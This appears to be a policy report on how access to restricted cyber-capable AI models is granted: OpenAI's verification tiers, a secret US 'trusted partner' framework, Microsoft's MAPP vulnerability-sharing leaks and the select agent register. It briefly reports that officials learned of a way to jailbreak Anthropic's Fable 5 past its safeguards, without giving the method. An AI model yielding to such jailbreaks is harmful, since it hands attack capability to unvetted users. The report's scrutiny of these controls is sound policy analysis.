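In November, OpenAI disclosed on a help page that it had fixed a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. Those users had to reapply, with no guarantee of getting back in. The page doesn't give the number of accounts, how long the error lasted or whether anyone had abused the access. No test of the model's safeguards would have caught this error, because it was in the process for admitting users.

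A reviewer could check admissions by examining a random sample of applications, including refused ones, to see whether OpenAI followed its own rules. The reviewer could also submit fake applications and count how many OpenAI accepted. This second method needs OpenAI's consent because it involves giving false information on the application form.

### Open applications and fairness

OpenAI promised in April to use "clear, objective criteria" for access to advanced capabilities. Some of its criteria fit that description, since an individual applicant can check in advance whether they are 18, have a paid plan and own a suitable security key. Refused applicants also know that they were refused, so they can compare their experiences or go to a journalist or a regulator. An organization that wasn't invited to Project Glasswing, however, may not know whether Anthropic considered it.

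Meeting the published requirements doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", but gives no weights or thresholds for these factors. Suppose two security firms of the same size, with the same certifications, apply for Red and only one gets in. The decision could reflect a security concern, a preference for existing customers or a mistake. The refused firm can't tell which, and support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it.

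Refusal rates would help, especially if they were given for each stage. If most small applicants failed the business check, OpenAI might need to accept other kinds of paperwork. If they passed it and then failed the internal review, favoritism would be more plausible. The rates would still leave out people who can't apply because Daybreak isn't available in their region. OpenAI's help pages don't list the excluded regions or explain each exclusion.

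One of OpenAI's rules is much easier to check. Under *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), every verified US government entity, whether federal, state, local or tribal, will get Blue access. If OpenAI turned down even one verified county, that would show it had broken the rule. A similar rule for hospitals or water utilities would make fairness and coverage easier to judge.

Open application therefore makes fairness easier to check for Blue than for the stronger models, where access is most valuable and outsiders know least about how users are selected. The February program offered its most permissive models by invitation, and in November OpenAI again chose a small group to receive GPT-6 Cyber first.

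### Developers as gatekeepers

Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. They now also compete on access to AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, which described vendors and researchers "scrambling for access" in June. A firm with a better model can find flaws that its competitors miss and use the results to win customers. Mosk found that outside researchers without Mythos Preview reported fewer flaws in participants' software, which is some evidence that exclusion matters.

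OpenAI's rules make partner status especially valuable. Ordinary approval covers only internal work, and the onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services". A company that wants to use the models in services for clients must join the partner program. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched the program in June. The 16 partners named in August include large consultancies, such as Accenture and PwC, and major security vendors, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. A small testing firm could have Blue or Red access and still be unable to sell the model-based services that these larger competitors can offer.

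OpenAI also has its own security products, including tools that scan code and prepare fixes, so it is choosing among companies that may compete with it. Shao reported that OpenAI sees security as an important way to increase its business sales. The research firm Gartner expected the AI security market to reach $51.3 billion in 2026. This does not prove that OpenAI has refused a competitor unfairly, and several of its partners sell security products themselves. But an excluded competitor would have good reason to ask for an independent review.

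OpenAI says it doesn't want this power. In April one of its representatives told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. The company has argued that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that verification lets it admit as many legitimate defenders as possible. CyberScoop's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber program* described the company as wary of having too much influence over which industries take part. The program's size, the $1 billion subsidy, and OpenAI's rule that buying its products doesn't guarantee access all support this argument.

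However, broad access to Blue is little help to a firm that needs Red or partner status. OpenAI must still decide who gets those, and until it publishes its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it is unfairly favoring some firms.

Competition between developers limits the power of any one of them. Anthropic has its own access tiers, and Google offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails. A firm that OpenAI refuses can apply to the others. If all three refuse, it may be unable to tell whether they share a legitimate concern about it or prefer larger customers.

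## The US government's trusted-partner list

When a company can't get a restricted AI model, the US government may have made that decision rather than the developer. Since June 2026, officials have helped choose the "trusted partners" that receive some of the most capable American models early. They haven't published the partners' names or the rules for choosing them, and in October they refused to give either to a nonprofit that had sued for both.

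### Section 3 of the June order

The arrangement comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to design the process.

The process starts with a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The agencies set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, makes that designation after consulting other officials. The agencies can share the test results with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

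The rest is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Under the order, the early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

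Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* pointed out that the 30-day period ends with a model's release to trusted partners, not to the public, although some news reports described it as a review before public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long partners can have a model to themselves, so everyone else could wait indefinitely.

The order does not require officials to publish their selection criteria, the number of partners or a report on what the partners do. It gives a company that they leave out no right to an explanation or an appeal. Under section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A rejected company would have to sue under another law, and it would first have to find out that officials had rejected it.

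The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". This is the closest the order comes to a coverage target, but nobody has to report how many hospitals or utilities received anything.

The law firm A&O Shearman noticed within a day that the criteria were missing, according to Just Security, and advised companies to approach the agencies "proactively". A company with lobbyists in Washington can follow that advice much more easily than a small water utility.

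### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued a mandatory export control directive barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The two products share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards, some of which Mythos 5 lacked.

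Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit over the program, alleges that the company had 90 minutes to comply and that the government had never before used this export control power to limit access to an AI model.

Outsiders had little evidence for judging whether the directive was justified. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and argued that other public models could find them too. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Amazon and other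 companies had warned about jailbreaks.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to downplay the problem, so an independent test would have helped. But officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing unit, to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

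Anthropic didn't dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted Congress to set up a "transparent, fair, clear" process for doing so, based on technical facts.

### The lists of June 26

Two weeks later, the government partly relented. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, Semafor reported. An annex to the letter, which the government hasn't published, listed more than 100 US institutions. Licensing restrictions still applied to companies not on the list. Lutnick could change the list at any time, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

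Accounts differ on who was on the list. Anthropic described organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". A source told Reuters, in a story that Hiru News republished, that the list included many Fortune 500 companies and many members of Project Glasswing. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) described the recipients as cybersecurity firms. All of these accounts could be partly right, since a list of 100 could include power companies, banks and security vendors, but none gives the number of each. The overlap with Glasswing suggests that officials worked partly from Anthropic's own choices. If so, the list may share any gaps in Glasswing's coverage.

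The one clue to the criteria is a Semafor report that US officials had worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Ties to China may therefore count against an applicant, but outsiders don't know what kind of tie is enough. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, complained that "no one knows how these companies are picked".

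On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one that handles science policy, had asked it to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the government had asked a US company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI told the public only that its partners' participation "has been shared with the government", Fortune (2026) reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a CNN story on Hiru News.

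Neither restriction lasted long. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and OpenAI scheduled the general release of GPT-5.6 for July 9, after the White House reportedly cleared it (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). Most companies therefore waited about two weeks for GPT-5.6, which is a small disadvantage, but a longer wait for a model that is better at hacking would matter more.

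DW reported that Lutnick lifted the controls on the condition that Anthropic look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Officials may therefore know about misuse that the public doesn't.

### Who chose the partners

The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed a July CNBC report that US officials were deciding who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models. CNBC's two unnamed sources expected the partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak to need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

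Records that the government described in October support CNBC's sources, at least on the choice of partners. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), they include messages in which officials told AI developers which trusted partners they had "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The official's denial may still be literally true, because it was about releases, and officials could decide who gets a model first without deciding whether the developer may release it.

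CNBC's source also linked this power to GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House announced on July 14. The June order called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes, but gave it no role in deciding who gets a model. The White House published only a short press release about GOLD EAGLE, so outsiders can't tell whether its role has grown.

It is also debatable how voluntary the arrangement is. Section 3 of the order rules out using it to create mandatory licensing, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* denied that the administration was "picking winners and losers". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the June directive was an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI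 had watched Anthropic lose two products in an evening, and accepted limits of its own two weeks later. The think tank, a critic of Trump, conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objected to leaving such decisions to a president without public rules or court review.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. It would not say what was in the framework or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Asked about the secrecy, an official told Axios that just because things were unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

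Officials went through the framework with selected companies the next day, and some of it leaked to reporters almost immediately. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. During the government's 30 days, officials must keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access.

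These are sensible misuse controls, but they apply to government employees. The leaks did not reveal what security trusted partners must have, or what happens to a partner that abuses a model. A partner can keep a model for longer than the government's 30 days and is probably easier to break into than a secure government facility, so its controls matter at least as much as the government's.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details. Even US allies didn't know whether their governments could become trusted partners. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that a developer that hadn't been at the meeting might have to decide, without reading the terms, whether to volunteer a model.

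### Demands for publication

Much of the criticism in August came from people who wanted clearer rules but did not necessarily oppose government review. Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). They accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers. But in a passage that Gillibrand's office published, they warned that even justified actions can do harm if the process is "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable".

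Twenty-eight organizations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking for the framework's release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They conceded there might be "legitimate reasons to withhold some portions" for confidentiality or national security. They asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but not for the partners' names.

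The coalition also argued that sharing the framework with only the biggest companies disadvantaged smaller and open-source developers. The reported exclusion of open models weakens part of this complaint, since their developers wouldn't have to go through the review. However, open-source maintainers could benefit a lot from early access to a model that finds flaws in their software. Protect Democracy complained that these maintainers seemed to have no way to become trusted partners.

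The Information reported in September that other companies were eager to join but didn't know how. Without a public application process, a company can't easily tell whether it was refused or didn't ask the right official. Nobody can calculate a refusal rate either, unless officials record who asked.

### Thirty withheld records

Protect Democracy had requested the framework and related records on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for US government documents. It sued four agencies on September 1. On October 30 the agencies refused to release any of the 30 records they had found, but they provided an index that describes each withheld record and gives the legal grounds for keeping it secret. The table is based on Bot Mutiny's account of the index.

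| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Grounds for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, privileged internal discussions |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | Privileged internal discussions |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the same law, confidential business information |

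The index is probably the best public evidence about how selection works. The government says it withheld the 28 messages because the partners come from "confidential customer lists" that the Office of the National Cyber Director received for national security purposes. Developers therefore seem to submit lists of their customers, and officials seem to clear some or all of them. If so, a hospital that doesn't already buy from OpenAI or Anthropic may never be considered, however important it is.

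The earliest message is from June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials had cleared some partners before they finished the rules. They may have used a draft or decided case by case. An excluded company would want to know whether officials later reviewed those choices.

The customer lists are a good reason to hide names, but the government claimed business confidentiality only for the messages, not for the framework.

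For the framework, it relied partly on the national security exemption, warning that disclosure could cause "grave damage". Some passages might cause such damage if released, such as details of where officials store an unreleased model. It's harder to believe this of all seven pages, because the order that created the framework is public and reporters published parts of the framework in August. The exemption also covers only classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark about unclassified things, unless officials later classified some or all of the framework.

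Protecting internal discussions is a stronger reason to withhold the draft order than to withhold a framework that the White House has called complete. Officials need privacy to discuss options, but a company deciding whether to volunteer a model needs to know which option they chose.

### Publishing the rules without the names

The program's rules need less secrecy than the partners' names, and the two seem to be in different documents. Officials could publish the framework and withhold the 28 messages. If the framework names any partners, officials could black out those lines. They could also keep the hacking test classified, since a developer that knew exactly how it worked might train a model to score just below the threshold. Protect Democracy explicitly excluded the test and the threshold from its request, but it did ask for the partners' identities.

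Publishing the rules alone would help fairness most. A company could see whether it was eligible, whom to ask and whether it could appeal. It could also object to a bad rule, such as a requirement to be an existing customer. More specific rules would let it check more. For example, if the rules promised access to every power company with more than a million customers, a rejected company of that size could prove that officials had broken them. But almost any decision would comply with rules that only repeated the order's aim of promoting "secure innovation".

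The public still couldn't check whether officials treated similar applicants alike. The Center for American Progress imagined the administration secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. The Democrats might learn from published rules that party committees were eligible, and they would know if officials had rejected them, but they wouldn't know that the Republicans had been admitted. An attestation from a reviewer who had seen both decisions could show whether the committees were treated alike without revealing the whole list.

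For coverage, the rules would show which industries and countries were eligible and which had priority, but not who took part. A list with no hospitals could still be consistent with a rule that put hospitals first. Officials could fix this by reporting the total number of participants in each industry. With more than 100 names on the June list alone, most of those totals would identify nobody, and officials could merge the smallest categories.

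Misuse controls would be the hardest to check. Outsiders could learn whether partners must log their use of a model, report a stolen password or accept inspections, but not whether partners complied. Security experts could point out weaknesses in these requirements. Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity, and those reports could help if the government published how many it received and what it did about them.

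Publishing only the names would let researchers count the hospitals and look for suspicious patterns, such as a surplus of political donors, but it would give them no criteria for judging individual decisions. It would also do more damage to partners that want to stay anonymous. Publishing the rules first is therefore the better compromise, even though it leaves coverage mostly unverified.

### The position in December 2026

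The framework was apparently still secret in early December. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had withheld the documents despite reaching an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government's reasons were valid. A judge could order the government to release the framework but not the messages, or let it withhold both.

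Congress had mostly written letters. In their August letter, the five Democrats called for a public framework set by statute (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Democrats pressed the White House again in October (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). Later that month, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to urge the administration to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). Their letter shows that concern about AI security crosses party lines, but not that Republicans want the framework published.

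Closed oversight would be a smaller concession than publication. A congressional committee could privately compare the list of partners with the framework and tell the public whether officials had followed their own rules. Protect Democracy alleged in September that Congress hadn't seen the rules, so even this check seems to have been missing.

On December 3, the leaders of the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic under a separate, nonbinding accord. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quoted Semafor. The auditors will reportedly examine safety at the companies. They won't be able to tell outsiders whether officials chose fairly from the customer lists that developers send to the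 government unless they also examine those lists.

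## Microsoft's early vulnerability warnings to security firms

Since 2008, Microsoft has told selected security firms about flaws in its software shortly before it releases the fixes. It publishes the firms' names, unlike the AI programs of 2026, which name only some of their participants. Outsiders have used the list to find firms with possible conflicts of interest, but they haven't been able to tell from it whether one of the firms was behind the attacks of 2021 and 2025, the two most damaging cases of a suspected leak.

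### How the program works

Microsoft releases its regular security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers can study a fix to work out which flaw it repairs, then attack customers who haven't installed it. When Microsoft (2008) announced the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), exploits sometimes appeared within hours of a release, and security firms were racing to study the same fixes to protect those customers. Through MAPP, Microsoft gives the firms a head start by sending them technical details and sometimes "proof-of-concept" code, which demonstrates a flaw. The firms then update their antivirus and intrusion prevention products to block attacks on the flaw.

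Many customers still need this protection. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* (November 2026) reported that 38% of critical exposures from the monthly releases stay unpatched for more than five days. An attacker using AI can now build an exploit within hours.

To join, a firm must sign a nondisclosure agreement and offer commercial products or services that actively protect Microsoft's customers. It must use Microsoft's vulnerability data to build its own protections, show that it can keep the data safe, and tell Microsoft about any duty to report flaws to third parties. It can't sell tools for attacking networks, even for authorized testing. As of July 2026, Microsoft sorted partners into four tiers.

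| Tier | Notice before the fix | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Includes all firms that must report flaws under a law or policy |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Firms with no such duty |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced partners that share threat data and have no such duty |
| Validate | Not stated | Invited partners that test Microsoft's guidance and have no such duty |

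The rules are inconsistent about where new partners start. Under one passage, they all begin in Entry, but under another, those without a reporting duty begin in Entry+. A new applicant therefore can't be sure whether it will get six or 24 hours' notice.

Partners must send Microsoft two reports after each monthly release. The first, after 10 days, gives feedback on the data. The second, after 30 days, lists the flaws the partner has built protections for, with data on how they performed. Microsoft can suspend or expel partners that don't meet its minimum requirements.

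The data and the program's operations are confidential, but partners can advertise their membership. An older version of Microsoft's rules required partners to agree to be publicly listed in order to join. Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* called the requirements "objective, measurable, and tailored", but the company kept the right to decide on membership "in its sole discretion", much as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

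### The 2012 leak

In March 2012, code demonstrating a critical Windows flaw appeared online within two days of the fix. Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who had discovered the flaw, recognized his own work in it. He had sold the flaw to HP's Zero Day Initiative, and both denied leaking the code. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*, the code also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used. These markers suggested that the code had passed through Microsoft.

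Microsoft quickly confirmed much of this. Wee (2012), writing for the company in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*, said the details appeared to match what it had sent MAPP partners. In early May, Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese firewall company, had broken its nondisclosure agreement and that Microsoft had removed it from the program.

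This is the only one of the three cases in which Microsoft publicly named a culprit. Outsiders had good evidence that the code came from the program, but only Microsoft's word that DPTech was responsible. Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* (2012) reports that Microsoft wouldn't explain how it had identified DPTech or what the firm had done. SecurityWeek couldn't reach DPTech for comment.

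Microsoft also tightened its controls from the May release onward, but gave no details. A year later, Microsoft's *Announcing the 2013 MSRC Progress Report featuring MAPP expansions* (2013) promised selected partners that met "stringent criteria" information three business days ahead, instead of the usual 24 hours. Longer notice helps partners build better protections, but it also gives a dishonest partner more time to pass the details on.

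### The Exchange attacks of 2021

In 2021, hackers compromised tens of thousands of organizations through flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Risky Business' *The West's Tepid China Deterrence Is Not Working*, the hackers were already exploiting the flaws in the days before Microsoft released fixes, so the company investigated whether a partner had tipped them off.

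Microsoft suspected at least two Chinese partners, according to a Bloomberg report that Claims Journal (2025) republished. The company didn't publicly name them or say it had confirmed a leak. Much of what outsiders learned came from anonymous sources. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Weighs Fixes to Code-Sharing Plan After Suspected Leak* (2021) relied on six people familiar with the program, some of them members who wouldn't give their names because of the nondisclosure agreement. The agreement was meant to keep flaws secret, but it also discouraged members from talking about a possible failure of the program.

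The sources said Microsoft was considering changes to how and when it shared data with at least some of its 81 partners. Others wanted it to go further. *Microsoft should suspend (then rethink) MAPP* (2021), from Ryan Naraine's newsletter Security Conversations, called for suspending the ANS and Validate tiers immediately. Ben Hawkes of Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws, thought the program's balance "favors attackers at the moment". Security expert Katie Moussouris suggested going back to 24 hours' notice for everyone.

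Microsoft has not publicly reported punishing either suspect in 2021. Four years later, Chinese partners were still receiving at least 24 hours' notice.

### The SharePoint attacks of 2025

The next suspected leak involved SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. A researcher had demonstrated a flaw in it at a hacking competition in Berlin in mid-May 2025, and Microsoft planned to release a fix on July 8. On July 7, at least three Chinese hacking groups began exploiting the flaw, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). The campaign breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons.

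Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, part of the security firm Trend Micro, publicly argued that "a leak happened here somewhere". He cited the timing and the fact that the attackers' method also got around the July 8 fix, according to Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers*, which quoted The Register. Other experts found it suspicious that several groups had attacked at once.

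Microsoft notified partners on June 24, July 3 and July 7, according to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Those dates are 14 days, five days and one day before the fix. The last two match the notice periods for the ANS tier and for what was then the entry tier. SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* quotes Childs as saying that the first warning normally goes out two weeks ahead. An entry-level partner would have learned of the flaw on the day Microsoft first saw attacks, which left little time to pass it to three groups. A partner in a higher tier would have had between four and 13 days before then. If there was a leak, it more likely came from a higher tier, but the public doesn't know which firms were in those tiers.

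The timing suggests a leak but doesn't prove one. Attackers could have found the flaw independently in the seven weeks after the Berlin competition. Microsoft wouldn't discuss the findings of its investigation and said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". China denied involvement in the attacks.

This time Microsoft did change its rules. In July 2025 it restricted partners in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government, and it confirmed the change to reporters in August. These partners no longer get proof-of-concept code. A spokesman said they would receive a general description when Microsoft released the fix. The 2026 rules are slightly more generous, allowing six hours' notice.

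*Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favors a tougher line on China, argued that the change "appears to confirm" that Beijing passed MAPP information to hackers. That goes too far, because Microsoft restricted everyone in the affected countries, which a company might do if it had found a leak but couldn't identify the culprit, or if it had found nothing and wanted to be careful.

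The reporting laws justify caution even without a proven leak. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours of discovery. Dakota Cary of the security firm SentinelOne found that China's foreign intelligence service can see these reports. If the law also covers flaws that a company learns about from Microsoft, a partner with five days' notice would have to report one before the fix came out. With six hours' notice, it could obey the law and still wait until the fix was public. But a company could also report before the deadline, so the shorter notice limits the damage from a leak without preventing one. The shorter notice also leaves the partners' customers in China, most of whom have nothing to do with hacking, with less protection than customers elsewhere.

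### What outsiders learned from the names

The Wire China counted 19 Chinese companies among the around 100 partners on the public list in 2025. It found that 12 of them were also on a public list of companies that support a vulnerability database run by China's Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service. Ten of the 12 were in the database's top tier, whose members submit at least 20 flaws a year, including at least three critical ones. Legendsec was one of those ten, and its parent company owned 13% of a Chinese hacking contractor.

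This check for conflicts of interest is useful and didn't require Microsoft's permission. It doesn't show that any of the 12 passed on Microsoft's information, since they could have met their quotas with flaws they found themselves. The list also let people debate Microsoft's choice of specific companies. Mei Danowski, who researches Chinese security firms, thought it reasonable for Microsoft to choose NSFOCUS and Venustech, two of the best-known companies, as long as they weren't under sanctions. Others argued that having Chinese partners helps the US see what China can do.

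Old copies of the list can also show which companies Microsoft has removed. In April 2021, Naraine noticed that Positive Technologies, a long-standing Russian partner, had disappeared from the list after the US sanctioned the company for helping Russian intelligence. Microsoft had earlier dropped the Chinese companies Huawei and Qihoo 360 after the US put them under export controls. Outsiders can't track removals this way for Mythos 5 because the US government's list of trusted partners is unpublished.

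The partner names also help outsiders check coverage and fairness. A hospital can look up whether its antivirus vendor is a partner. A firm that Microsoft rejected for selling attack tools can check whether any listed partner sells them and complain if one does. These checks are possible only because Microsoft publishes both its criteria and the names.

Publishing the names seems to have done the partners little harm. None of the public accounts of the three cases suggests that an attacker used the list to choose a victim. Since security firms also benefit from the publicity, AI developers could name the security vendors in their programs, as Microsoft has, and still keep the names of utilities and hospitals private.

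### What the list left out

Microsoft's partner page lists only company names, without tiers or countries. Comparing copies from different dates can therefore show that a company was expelled, but not that it was demoted. In 2026 the page still listed Alibaba, Baidu and several other Chinese companies, with no sign that Microsoft had restricted them. Microsoft also declined to say which companies the 2025 change affected.

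In 2021, Naraine had asked for the names of the top-tier partners and a record of what they had received. Outsiders could have used that information to narrow the list of SharePoint suspects to the firms that knew of the flaw by July 3. Instead, all 19 Chinese partners came under suspicion, and an innocent firm in the lowest tier had no official record to cite in its defense. Publishing partners' names without their tiers may be worse for such a firm than publishing both.

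The list also doesn't show how well Microsoft watches its partners. The company described its precautions against abuse as "both known and confidential". Some secrecy is reasonable, because a partner that knew how Microsoft traces leaks could avoid getting caught. But Microsoft could publish how many partners it investigated, suspended, demoted or expelled each year. It has been willing to publish flattering details, such as its 2019 announcement of which partners had contributed most.

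### Sharing information and hosting a model

Expelling DPTech kept it from receiving later warnings, but Microsoft couldn't take back what it had already sent. Microsoft also couldn't see what partners did with the details, which is partly why the later investigations were difficult. The main protection is that the information becomes less useful as customers install the fix.

A restricted AI model usually stays on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can record participants' requests, look for signs of abuse and close accounts. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off every user of two models in one evening. If hackers exploited an unpatched flaw, a developer with good records could look for participants who had used the model to study that software, whereas Microsoft had no such records of what its partners did.

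This advantage depends on the developer keeping the records and noticing the abuse. Some customers have agreements that limit data retention, and the intruders who reached Mythos in April weren't approved participants. Closing a participant's account also won't get back a working exploit it has already downloaded, just as Microsoft can't take back a warning it has already sent. The danger may last longer with AI, because Microsoft's partners learn of a flaw days before the fix, while a flaw found with AI may have no fix for months.

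Some of Microsoft's rules would work for AI access programs. Developers could ask every applicant whether any law requires it to report flaws to a government, and publish what happens to those that answer yes. Microsoft's partners also have to account for their protections every month or risk losing access. AI developers could copy this 30-day report, which would help fill the gap in Anthropic's data on patches, and publish the totals for each industry without naming anyone.

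## The US register of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

The US government keeps a confidential register of the laboratories that are allowed to hold anthrax, Ebola virus and other dangerous pathogens. Every year it publishes how many laboratories there are, how many accidents they reported and how many people it barred from the work, but it does not name the laboratories. The accident figures depend on laboratories noticing their own mistakes. For example, an Army laboratory unknowingly shipped live anthrax around the world from 2004 to 2015.

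### Getting on the register

Congress created the first version of the Federal Select Agent Program in 1996, after someone unlawfully obtained plague bacteria by mail order. That version covered only transfers of pathogens. In 2002, after the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the program to cover possession and use. Two agencies run the program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles threats to people, and a branch of the Department of Agriculture handles threats to animals and plants.

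The pathogens and toxins on the program's list are called select agents. They include the viruses that cause smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, a bacterium that makes plants wilt, and the toxin ricin. The most dangerous, such as the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, are in "Tier 1" and need stricter security.

To register, a laboratory lists its select agents, the people who will handle them, the work they will do and where they will do it. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, which lasts up to three years. The laboratory also needs approval for each transfer and for some experiments, such as making certain pathogens resistant to drugs.

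The FBI checks everyone who applies for access against criminal, immigration and national security databases. The law bars some groups, including unlawful drug users and people convicted of serious crimes. The program can also refuse someone whom federal agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. It must notify anyone it refuses, and that person can ask for a review and then go to court. The government can rely on evidence without showing it to the person if disclosing it could compromise national security or an investigation.

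Inspections may be announced or unannounced. Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release. A loss is a failure to account for material, and a release can be a spill, a needlestick or a bite from an infected animal. Unregistered laboratories must also report, for example when a hospital finds a select agent in a patient's sample.

### The identity shield

Under *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* (42 U.S.C. § 262a(h)), federal agencies answering freedom of information requests can't disclose a registered laboratory's identity or location, which select agents it has, how it guards them, or its notifications of thefts, losses and releases. Inspection reports have weaker protection, since an agency can use this law to withhold identifying passages only if it decides that disclosure would endanger public health or safety.

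The shield has several limits:

- It doesn't cover statistics, including totals for registrations, refusals and inspection results.
- It doesn't allow agencies to withhold anything from Congress. Since December 2022, the health secretary has had 72 hours to tell two congressional committees about a theft, loss or release at a federal laboratory, including which laboratory it was. The law sets no such deadline for accidents at universities or companies.
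- It restricts federal agencies, so nothing in it stops a university from announcing that it is registered.

If a release threatens public health, the secretary must also alert local health authorities and, if necessary, the public. The program's general rules are public, unlike the rules for choosing the government's trusted AI partners.

### The annual report

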